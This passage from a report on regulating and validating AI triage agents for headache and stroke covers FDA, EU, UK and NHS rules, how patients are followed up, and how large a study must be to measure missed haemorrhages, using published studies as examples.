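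The FDA also asks whether functions for patients may be riskier than those for professionals, because patients are less able to judge an answer. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks a similar question about software that general doctors use in place of specialists. With headache, for example, a family doctor is less likely than a neurologist to notice that giant cell arteritis is missing from a list of possible diagnoses.

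### Testing an agent's competence

The FDA is considering an assessment loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. It would begin with benchmarking, in which the developer runs the product through many test cases without patients. The agency suggests ten areas, from which a developer would choose according to the product's use and risk. Several correspond to failures described earlier:

| Area in the FDA's list | What it could mean for headache and stroke |
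|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies and escalating | How soon the agent sends a patient with a thunderclap headache to hospital, and how many patients with migraine it sends too |
| Gathering information | Whether it asks for the onset time or settles on migraine too early |
| Calibration and deferral | Whether it admits that it cannot decide when a fact is missing |
| Robustness | Whether the advice changes when the patient uses different words |
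| Performance in subgroups | Whether women and younger adults get less urgent advice |
| Agentic skills | Whether it notices that a record search has failed, and waits for a person before doing something irreversible |

The other areas are clinical knowledge, calculations, communication and staying within the product's purpose. The developer would have to test the final product as hospitals will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

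Clinical confirmation would then test the product under more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five approaches: tests on past patients' data, silent trials, conversations with actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies, which follow new patients. Not every product would need a prospective study. When there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. The choice of comparison would matter for subarachnoid haemorrhage, because doctors in the British study described earlier missed very few cases, and a typical doctor may miss more.

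Lenz points out that these steps closely resemble the checks developers already carry out on other devices. In her view, the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a developer, before setting a pass mark, should specify what a generative product must do. For a must-not-miss diagnosis, that means first agreeing on an acceptable miss rate, which a benchmark cannot determine.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch if the developer monitored the product closely afterwards. Innolitics, which builds such monitoring systems and so stands to gain, favours this approach, arguing that a study before launch measures only one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Lenz reports that the FDA has suggested similar arrangements before but has been reluctant to adopt them.

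Monitoring an agent after launch seems a poor substitute for a large test beforehand when the condition is rare and deadly. If 1% of headache patients have a subarachnoid haemorrhage and an agent misses 5% of those, it will miss five haemorrhages in every 10,000 headache patients. A hospital would learn of the misses only if those patients came back or someone traced them, and by then some might have died. Monitoring is still necessary because an agent can change after launch.

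In the paper, the FDA asks specifically whether agents that carry out several steps or use other software need extra evaluation and oversight, but it proposes no separate system for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Some of these agents may not be devices. In the stroke-team alert, for instance, finding a telephone number would presumably not be a device function, but deciding whether to call would be.

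The developer also depends on the model supplier, which may update the model without warning. The FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model for device makers to cite in their submissions. This could help a device maker that does not know how its model was trained, but the agency recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose it.

### Responses to the paper

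The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that more than 500 comments gave competing advice. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that hospitals' and doctors' groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their products, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, calls for risk-based oversight.

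The providers' argument is convincing for the underlying model and for testing before launch, because a single hospital sees too few haemorrhages to measure a miss rate. It is weaker for what only the hospital controls, such as how busy the nurse is or whether staff are reassured when there is no alert. ContaCT's study could not have shown how each hospital would use the software.

The most detailed objections are in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It argues that without them, companies will describe similar products differently and FDA reviewers will have no common standard. For example, changing the order or prominence of the diagnoses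 in the diagnosis list could move the list from providing information towards giving direction.

The Chamber also fears sharp jumps in requirements between neighbouring parts of the grid, which would encourage companies to design products to fall on the less regulated side of a boundary instead of reducing risk. The existing exemption already creates that incentive. A company can strengthen its claim to exemption by turning an instruction into a list of options, even if a hurried doctor always picks the first one.

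The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier just because a patient uses it. It would rather judge risk by what happens between the output and the medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the advice and how urgent the situation is. That test is sensible, but the patient app would still be risky under it, because a person with a thunderclap headache who follows advice to stay at home acts immediately, with nobody to review the advice. An app that prepares questions for next month's appointment would be much less risky.

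The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests that software has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information and recognising when to escalate. In practice, these differ little from the FDA's ten areas, but the narrower wording would at least discourage a company from presenting a good overall score as evidence that its agent can find a haemorrhage.

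### What applies now

As Covington points out, the discussion paper does not settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the axes relate to the FDA's three existing device classes. Formal guidance could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy through its decisions on individual products. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 the agency was still planning its policy on generative AI.

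The FDA is also reviewing how software outside the device definition affects patient safety, and asked for comments by 13 August 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. For now, the January guidance and the ordinary device routes apply. A developer of any of the four versions for emergency use should plan for FDA review or get written confirmation from the agency that review is not needed.

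State laws add duties that apply whether or not the software is a device. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to or speak with patients about clinical matters. They must tell the patient that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. A California hospital that offered the patient app would have to give this notice, but it would not need one for the diagnosis list, which only the doctor sees.

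Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients about any AI used in their care. They must normally do this by the day of treatment, but in an emergency they may do it later, as soon as reasonably possible. A stroke team would therefore not have to delay a scan to explain the software. Neither law requires anyone to show that the software's advice is correct.

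## Device and AI rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, an agent intended to diagnose or triage headache is a medical device whether its user is a neurologist or a patient. EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Within two years, such an agent will also have to meet the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Great Britain still classifies devices under older, looser rules, but hospitals in England must also follow NHS safety standards.

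### When software is a device in the EU

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Regulators judge that intention from the label, instructions, advertising and the manufacturer's other statements. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that whether software is a device depends on what the manufacturer claims it does, not on how it works. A fixed questionnaire and a language model sold with the same claims therefore have the same status.

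The software must also do more than store, send or search information, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. An agent that applies a headache guideline to the 58-year-old woman with the heavy arm is a device, while an app that only displays the guideline is not.

These tests come from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025). National regulators wrote the guidance together, and it is not legally binding. National authorities and courts decide borderline cases one by one, so two countries could disagree about the same product until the EU's Court of Justice settled the matter.

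### Rule 11 and the class of a headache agent

The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software is in class IIb instead if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2021-24 Examples for Software Classification*.

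If the agent tells the woman that she can see her family doctor in the morning, the information is a level of urgency and the decision is to stay at home. A burst aneurysm could kill her overnight, and giant cell arteritis could permanently blind her. Either possibility puts the agent in class III. Under the rule, the class depends on how severe the harm could be, not how often it happens, so a low miss rate does not lower the class.

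Read this way, Rule 11 would put a great deal of medical software in class III, because few medical decisions can never end in a death. The regulators' guidance is more lenient. As RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* describes, it combines the importance of the information with the state of the patient:

| State of the patient | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step in care | Software only informs |
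|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The international framework behind this table counts triage as driving the next step in care, so a developer can argue for class IIb. The argument is reasonable for software at a triage desk, where a nurse makes the decision and a doctor sees the patient later. It is much weaker for an app used at home, because advice to stay there may not lead to any further care. The guidance places software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment in the stricter class III.

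### What the class requires

A manufacturer can certify most class I software itself. Software in class IIa or above needs a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved to audit manufacturers and their products. The notified body examines the technical file of every class III device, but can examine a sample of files for most class IIb devices.

The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation. For a headache agent, this means showing that the urgency levels correspond to real differences in risk, that the software assigns them accurately, and that it does so in the patients it is meant for. The manufacturer of a class III device normally has to run its own clinical investigation or justify relying on existing data. After launch it must keep collecting clinical data, update its safety report every year and report serious incidents, normally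 within ten days if a patient has died.

A hospital that builds an agent for its own patients can, under some conditions, avoid assessment by a notified body. It must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and it cannot transfer the software to another organisation.

### Two ways to be high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and a headache agent can qualify as one in two ways. The first is through device law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by a notified body. Any agent in class IIa or above meets this condition. The European Commission counts a false negative as a failure when judging whether a component affects safety, so the part of a larger product that decides whether a headache is urgent would count as a safety component.

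The other way is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples close to the ones in emergency headache and stroke:

| System | High-risk under point 5(d)? |
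|---|---|
| Listens to an emergency call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening condition | Yes |
| Ranks calls waiting in a queue, while a person decides whom to answer first | Yes |
| Prioritises emergency department patients without making a clinical assessment | Yes |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords without judging urgency | No |

If a company persuaded a regulator that its triage tool was not a device, or was only class I, the tool would therefore avoid the device route but still fall under Annex III. The same is probably true of a triage agent that a hospital builds itself.

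The European Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a use appears in Annex III. A provider can claim an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. An agent that estimates a patient's risk from personal data almost certainly does so. The draft treats linked agents with a combined high-risk purpose as one system, so the seven red-flag agents described earlier would count as one.

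These guidelines are not binding. The European Commission published the draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July.

### Duties for developers and hospitals

The AI Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the provider, and the hospital that uses it the deployer. (The nurse or patient at the screen is the "user" under device law, a different role, as Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) points out.)

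Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk agent must manage its risks, control the quality of its training and test data, document how it works and show that it is accurate and robust. The provider must also design the agent so that people can oversee it. Those overseers must be aware of automation bias, which the act names explicitly, and be able to disregard or stop the output. A pop-up that a nurse can dismiss may not satisfy this requirement if she has only four seconds to read it. For an app used at home, the provider will have to decide who oversees it, since the patient is poorly placed to do so.

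The agent must also record events automatically, and the provider and hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A useful log for headache would include each question and answer, the recorded onset time, the model version, the advice and any override by a clinician. A family may not complain about a missed haemorrhage until more than six months later, so a hospital should keep these logs with the medical record.

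Hospitals must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to overrule the agent, monitor its performance and stop using it if it seems dangerous. A public hospital that deploys an Annex III system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. For triage, this assessment should include checking whether women or patients with limited English or French get less urgent advice.

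The act also requires a provider and the company that supplies its language model to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026 the timetable is:

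| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 (in force) | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for devices that need a notified body |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

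A headache triage agent may be both an Annex III system and a regulated device. The Omnibus requires such a product to undergo the assessment in device law, but does not specify which date applies. The draft guidelines suggest that Annex III matters only when the device route is unavailable, which would support the August 2028 date. But they also describe devices as "also" high-risk under the device route, which could mean that both routes apply. A developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date, December 2027.

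An agent already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, apart from the 2030 deadline. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to keep an old model in service, even when a newer one would miss fewer emergencies.

The device rules may change too. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify them and move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. Most of the act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in that section. The Omnibus moved machinery there in July 2026 but left medical devices where they were. The Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) also cover the annex that contains Rule 11, so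 an agent's class could change. Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the proposal before it takes effect, and until then developers have to work with the present rule.

### Device classes in Great Britain

Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. England, Scotland and Wales use the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from an older European directive and have the same four classes but no Rule 11. Software usually falls in class I unless it allows a direct diagnosis, which puts it in class IIa. The maker of a class I product registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and self-certifies that it meets the rules. A headache app that needs a class III assessment in the EU could therefore go on sale in Great Britain without an outside check.

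The UK government plans to classify software by the same international framework that European regulators use, which would move many products out of class I. A developer of a triage agent should expect to need an outside assessment and start collecting evidence for it now.

The MHRA is also testing how its rules work for AI. Since 2024 its AI Airlock has let selected companies try out products under the regulator's supervision and work through problems such as invented facts. Taking part does not mean a product is approved.

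In September 2025 the agency set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the present framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The figure shows dissatisfaction among those who chose to respond, but not what they want instead, because a company that finds the rules too slow could give the same answer as a patient who finds them too weak.

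The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists faster access to safe products, continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information and stronger powers to protect patients among the recommendations. Public safety information would help a hospital most if it included emergencies missed at other hospitals. The recommendations have no legal force, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that the government will respond separately.

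### NHS safety standards and a hazard-log entry

Two standards apply to health software in England, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the software. Both organisations must name a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. They must also keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how bad and how likely it is, and what reduces the risk. Each organisation's officer approves a safety case based on its log before the software goes live.

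The entry below is an invented example for a telephone agent that triages 10,000 adults with headache a year, about 100 of whom have a subarachnoid haemorrhage. It uses the usual NHS scale, from 1 (lowest risk) to 5 (highest).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Agent reassures a patient with subarachnoid haemorrhage |
| Possible causes | Agent does not ask how fast the pain peaked; accepts "another migraine"; ignores weakness that has passed; trusts a normal CT without checking when it took place; gives different advice after a model update |
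| Harm | Second bleed at home, causing death or permanent disability |
| Initial risk | Catastrophic, because one fault can affect several patients; medium likelihood; rating 4 |
| Manufacturer's controls | Program code blocks advice to stay at home after a sudden headache, after any weakness or when the onset time is unknown; full retest after every change to the model or its instructions |
| Hospital's controls | A nurse speaks to every patient whom the agent would send to self-care or a routine appointment, and sees the patient's own words first |
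| Evidence | No unsafe advice in 300 independent simulated haemorrhages; audit of nurse reviews not yet complete |
| Remaining risk | Catastrophic; low likelihood; rating 4 |
| Owners | Clinical safety officers of the manufacturer and the hospital |
| Status | Open; not acceptable for live use |

The entry stays open even though the agent succeeded in all 300 tests, because that result rules out only a failure rate above about 1%. With 100 haemorrhages a year, the agent alone could still wrongly reassure one patient annually. To lower the rating to 3, the officers would need evidence from both the nurse's check and the agent that the likelihood is "very low". Even a rating of 3 is tolerable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. The severity stays the same because no control makes a burst aneurysm less deadly once a patient has been wrongly reassured.

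The hospital cannot simply copy the manufacturer's log, because the manufacturer may assume, for example, that a nurse speaks to every patient when nobody at the hospital covers the line after midnight.

### General chatbots and disclaimers

EU and British device law both consider what the maker intends a product to do, so a general chatbot does not become a medical device just because people ask it about headaches. A general assistant sold without medical claims is probably outside the rules. The MHRA took this view of language models in 2023, but said that a model developed, adapted or directed towards a medical purpose is likely to be a device.

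A disclaimer does not keep a product outside the device rules if its marketing or features show a medical purpose. "Not for diagnosis" in the terms of service counts for little if an advertisement shows a woman asking whether her headache is a stroke. A service that reads someone's medical record and tells her how soon to seek care looks very much like triage, whatever its maker calls it. A service that explains the words in a scan report is more likely to fall outside the rules.

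The AI Act may be stricter with providers that do not say which uses they exclude. Under the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote them. A chatbot maker could avoid high-risk status by stating the limits clearly everywhere, but a patient with a thunderclap headache could still ask the chatbot for advice.

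A hospital that instructs a general chatbot to triage headache patients changes the chatbot's intended purpose. This makes the chatbot a regulated product, and the hospital takes on the provider's duties under the AI Act. The original company must normally share documentation and known failures with the hospital, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the hospital would have to prove that the model is safe while knowing little about it.

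### The same products in three jurisdictions

The four versions of the headache and stroke agent from the American analysis would probably fare as follows, with a general chatbot added:

| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis list for emergency doctors | Probably a device | Device, probably IIb | Device, I or IIa |
| Stroke-team alert | Device | Device, IIb or III | Device, I or IIa |
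| CT reader | Device | Device, III if it guides treatment | Device, probably IIa |
| Patient app | Device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules | Device, III on the wording of Rule 11 | Device, I or IIa |
| General chatbot with no medical claims | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |

The rules differ most for the patient app. The FDA may not regulate it and Britain may let its maker certify it, while the EU could require its most thorough assessment. The EU's position suits the risk better, because no one checks the app's advice before it reaches the patient. A company that wants to sell in all three markets should first collect evidence to the EU standard. An English hospital will still need its own hazard log.

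## Validating on real patients and monitoring after launch

An agent can satisfy the device rules and still miss haemorrhages at a particular hospital. Tests on simulated patients cannot rule this out, because real patients contradict themselves and often arrive with several complaints at once. A hospital can test the agent on its own patients in five stages, and the agent does not affect anyone's care until the third stage.

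| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past consecutive cases | How often the agent under-triages and over-triages when it reads real notes | What it would have asked; how staff react | It clears a seriously ill patient whose notes gave enough reason for suspicion |
| Silent trial | Whether it works on live data, and in time to be useful | Any effect on staff or patients | Advice comes after the decision, essential facts are often missing, or there are more referrals than the department can handle |
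| Supervised use | How staff use, follow and overrule it | Whether patients do better | Staff follow its errors, or stop using it |
| Randomised or stepped trial | Whether care changes because of the agent | Rare misses, unless the trial is enormous | An independent committee finds more harm with the agent |
| Monitoring | Misses and changes after launch | What would have happened without the agent | The agent reaches a limit that the hospital wrote down beforehand |

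If an agent fails a stage, the developer has to repair it, and the hospital should test the new version on fresh cases. It might pass the old cases only because the developer fitted the repair to them.

### Past cases from the hospital's own records

The first stage uses the records of every patient who came with a headache or stroke-like symptoms during a set period, because hand-picking cases would tend to leave out patients with poor notes and confusing histories. The agent gets only what staff had written by the time of the decision. Clinicians who have not seen the agent's advice then use the later records to determine what each patient had.

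Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, carried out the best-known study of this kind. They randomly selected 80 patients whom a Boston emergency department had admitted during a two-week period, and could retrieve the records of 79. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the visit. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and could rarely guess. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it:

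| Information available | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| At admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The gap between o1 and the better internist is nine patients at triage and three at admission. The version published in *Science* in April 2026 has 76 patients and similar results, with the model scoring 67.1% at triage and the doctors 50.0% to 55.3%, according to epocrates. Current models would probably do better than o1, which dates from December 2024.

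Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that the model works with the "messy real-world data" of an emergency department, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Testing on such data is an advance on using tidy written cases. But the triage data included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, so the model built on a professional's judgement. The study also included only patients admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. Hospitals usually send patients with strokes and brain haemorrhages to other units, and a patient wrongly sent home with "migraine" could not have been in the sample.

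The researchers did not measure harm, because nobody acted on the lists. Brodeur points out in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model may name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that could hurt the patient. In a separate experiment with 18 written cases, an earlier version of o1 listed a median of 92% of the dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses, not significantly more than doctors did.

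Other researchers have used far more records. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes from 228,104 children's visits and asked which child was more urgently ill. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result does not show how many emergencies a department would miss, because that depends on the threshold the department sets for urgent care. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested several models on 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. If 1 to 4% of such patients have a headache and 1% of those have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, the sample contains only four to 16 haemorrhages.

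An agent tested on past records also cannot ask the patient questions. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, came closer to real use by testing models on actual triage conversations from Korean emergency departments. These conversations preserve what the patient said, but the nurse had already chosen the questions. A hospital can use them to test whether the agent notices a heavy arm that the patient mentioned, but not whether it would have asked about one.

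### How many haemorrhages a study needs

As with simulated emergencies, ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 haemorrhages with no misses. An agent with a true miss rate of m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of missing none of n haemorrhages. If m is 1%, that chance falls to 5% after about 300 haemorrhages.

One hospital cannot collect that many. Sjulstad, Brekke and colleagues (2025), in *Sudden severe headache in the emergency department*, went through the records of every alert patient with a sudden severe headache at Nordland Hospital in Norway from 2008 to 2020. In those 13 years there were 588 patients, of whom 9.9%, or about 58, had a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The table shows what the calculation means for a hospital of that size, including the larger numbers needed if the agent misses a few:

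| Misses in the study | Haemorrhages needed to rule out a rate above 1% | Patients with sudden severe headache | Years at Nordland's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 67 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,800 | 106 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,400 | 141 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,800 | 173 |

If the study counted only burst aneurysms, of which Nordland had 38, even the sample in the first row would take about 103 years to collect. If the agent assesses every headache, not just sudden ones, the prevalence falls to about 1% and the study needs 30,000 patients.

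The minimum of 300 cases is also a harsh test, because an agent that misses one haemorrhage in 500 on average would get through it without a miss only 55% of the time. The same agent would pass a 775-case study that allows up to three misses 93% of the time. A developer confident in its product therefore has good reason to pay for the larger study.

Twenty hospitals like Nordland could collect 300 haemorrhages in a little over three years, but the model supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. The British study of sudden headache described earlier needed 88 departments and three years to find 237. Pooling past records from many hospitals is more practical for haemorrhage, because an agent can work through ten years of notes in days. Each hospital can then use its own smaller sample to check for problems that show up quickly, such as missing onset times or too many referrals.

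The other shortcut is to enrich the sample by adding patients with known haemorrhages. The audit of neurosurgical centres in the UK and Ireland recorded 10,187 haemorrhages in three years, or about 280 a month, so a national register could supply 300 cases almost at once. But a register contains only diagnosed patients, so it leaves out the missed cases that an agent most needs to find.

To see how large this bias can be, suppose that out of 100 haemorrhages, 90 are typical and the agent misses 1% of them, while ten are vague and it misses 20%. Its true miss rate is 2.9%. If only two of the ten vague cases reached the register, its miss rate there would be 1.4%, less than half the true figure. The notes add to this bias, because a doctor who suspects a haemorrhage records the onset time and the stiff neck more carefully.

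Enrichment also inflates the positive predictive value, just as the high share of strokes among the Bergen test calls did. Researchers can correct this by taking all the haemorrhages and a random share of the other headaches from the same hospitals and years, then weighting the results back to the real proportions. Weighting does not account for patients missing from the register, so researchers have to find them by starting from everyone who came in with a headache and searching records of later admissions and deaths.

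### The silent trial

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software runs on data from current patients, but the staff treating them cannot see its output. This tests how the agent handles problems that past records don't show, such as a blood pressure reading that arrives 40 minutes late, a nurse's shorthand like "HA since am" (headache since this morning), or a record system outage. Staff treat patients as usual, so the agent's advice cannot influence the diagnosis that researchers later use to judge it.

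The hospital can compare the agent's referrals and tests with what doctors ordered. In *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026), a prospective feasibility study, the model took a structured history well but tended to recommend admission and extra tests more than the doctors did. If a silent trial shows the same tendency in a department's own agent, the department can adjust the threshold before any patient waits for an unnecessary scan.

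An agent that interviews patients cannot be entirely silent. It can question patients in the waiting room with only its advice hidden, but its questions may still prompt a patient to mention a symptom to the nurse. Alternatively, it can listen to the nurse's interview and log what it would have asked.

The protocol also has to cover cases where the hidden advice is right. If the agent flags a haemorrhage in a patient whom the doctor is about to send home, the patient could die if the warning is withheld. A clinician outside the treating team should see emergency flags as they appear and have the authority to intervene. Researchers should record the treating doctor's decision before any intervention, or diagnoses that the doctor missed and the agent caught will be credited to the department.

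A few weeks of silent trial are enough to find technical faults. But a hospital the size of Nordland, with 45 cases of sudden headache a year, would expect only about one haemorrhage in three months, so a trial of that length with no missed haemorrhages would provide almost no evidence of how often the agent misses them.

### Following patients who went home

An agent can appear to miss nothing if nobody follows up the patients it clears. If it advises against a scan and the doctor agrees, no test result will show whether they were wrong. The British headache study followed everyone for 28 days and found one of its 237 haemorrhages only through that follow-up. At Nordland, Sjulstad and colleagues checked for later admissions and deaths until April 2022 and attributed none to an overlooked haemorrhage.

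Follow-up should combine regional or national admissions data, death records and a phone call, because a hospital's own records can miss a patient who got the wrong advice and then went to another hospital or died at home. It should be the same for patients the agent referred and those it cleared. For haemorrhage and stroke, 30 days is a sensible minimum. Giant cell arteritis can take longer to become apparent, so three months would be safer.

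The study should report how many patients it could not trace, because patients who have had a stroke or died are the hardest to reach by phone. Suppose the agent clears 1,000 people, and researchers reach 950 of them and find two missed diagnoses. The miss rate among those reached is 0.2%, but if five of the other 50 had a serious cause, the rate for the whole group is 0.7%.

Follow-up of this kind is feasible for language-model studies. For *An explainable multi-agent system for syncope diagnosis and prognosis* (Furlan, 2026), researchers at three hospitals collected 30-day outcomes for 266 consecutive patients who had fainted. The system predicted 30-day events less well than it classified the cause of the faint. Without follow-up after patients left the hospital, the study would have reported only the better result.

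### Supervised use

Once clinicians can see the agent's advice, the hospital is also testing their behaviour. At this stage, a clinician should still assess every patient independently of the agent and make the final decision.

The most useful example is SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models at Rambam, a large hospital in Israel. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the software. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the software, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

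Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% during the study. Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. If half of the doctors open it at the start of an eight-hour shift, the odds fall from 1 to 0.72⁸, or 0.07, by the end, when only about 7% would open it. Yesil attributes the overall decline to tiredness, but tiredness within a shift does not explain why use fell over four weeks. The novelty may have worn off. Either way, a hospital cannot rely on optional software to catch errors late in a night shift.

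The safety result is encouraging but provides little evidence about headache. If 1 to 4% of the 1,138 patients had a headache, that is 11 to 46 people, most likely none with a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Finding one inappropriate output in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

Hospitals' own accounts of such systems tend to be more favorable. AFORAM, a group of Rambam's supporters, quotes a professor there who says SHAKED has already shortened admission times and waits for specialists, but the four-week comparison hardly supports that claim. The group also describes a young woman with stroke-like symptoms. As staff prepared to activate the stroke protocol, the system alerted them that she had had complex dental work two weeks earlier, a possible source of infection. The alert may have been very useful, but a similar one could delay treatment for someone who has had dental work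 and is also having a stroke. Only a count of all such alerts would show which happens more often.

During supervised use, the hospital should log every output, whether the clinician opened it, what she did and what happened to the patient. According to its registration, a Rambam study on Syfrah is designed to do part of this by measuring how the software affects doctors' accuracy and separately comparing its recommendations with the outcomes of past patients.

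### Randomised and stepped trials

Comparing the months before and after launch cannot show that an agent improved care. Xi reports that patients moved faster through a department that had adopted an AI triage tool, but extra nurses or a mild winter can have the same effect. Researchers can deal with this by randomising patients, clinicians or whole departments. In a stepped trial, every department eventually gets the agent, in random order, and serves as a comparison until then.

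Most randomised trials of medical language models have tested doctors on written cases, as Everett and colleagues did with 70 clinicians. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a trial with real patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya to use the electronic record with or without a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. The model checked their notes and raised a red alert for anything it classed as wrong or harmful. The system used GPT-4o when *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed its earlier outputs.

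Among 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction because the groups were unevenly spread. One clinic, for instance, contributed 329 patients to the model group and 24 to the comparison group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

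The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none to the software. In the main analysis, 14 patients with the model and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. With so few events, the odds of either outcome could be anywhere from 70% lower to 94% higher with the model than without it. The researchers also lost track of 61 patients in the model group and 29 in the other. These losses matter because the groups had only 102 and 94 treatment failures, respectively.

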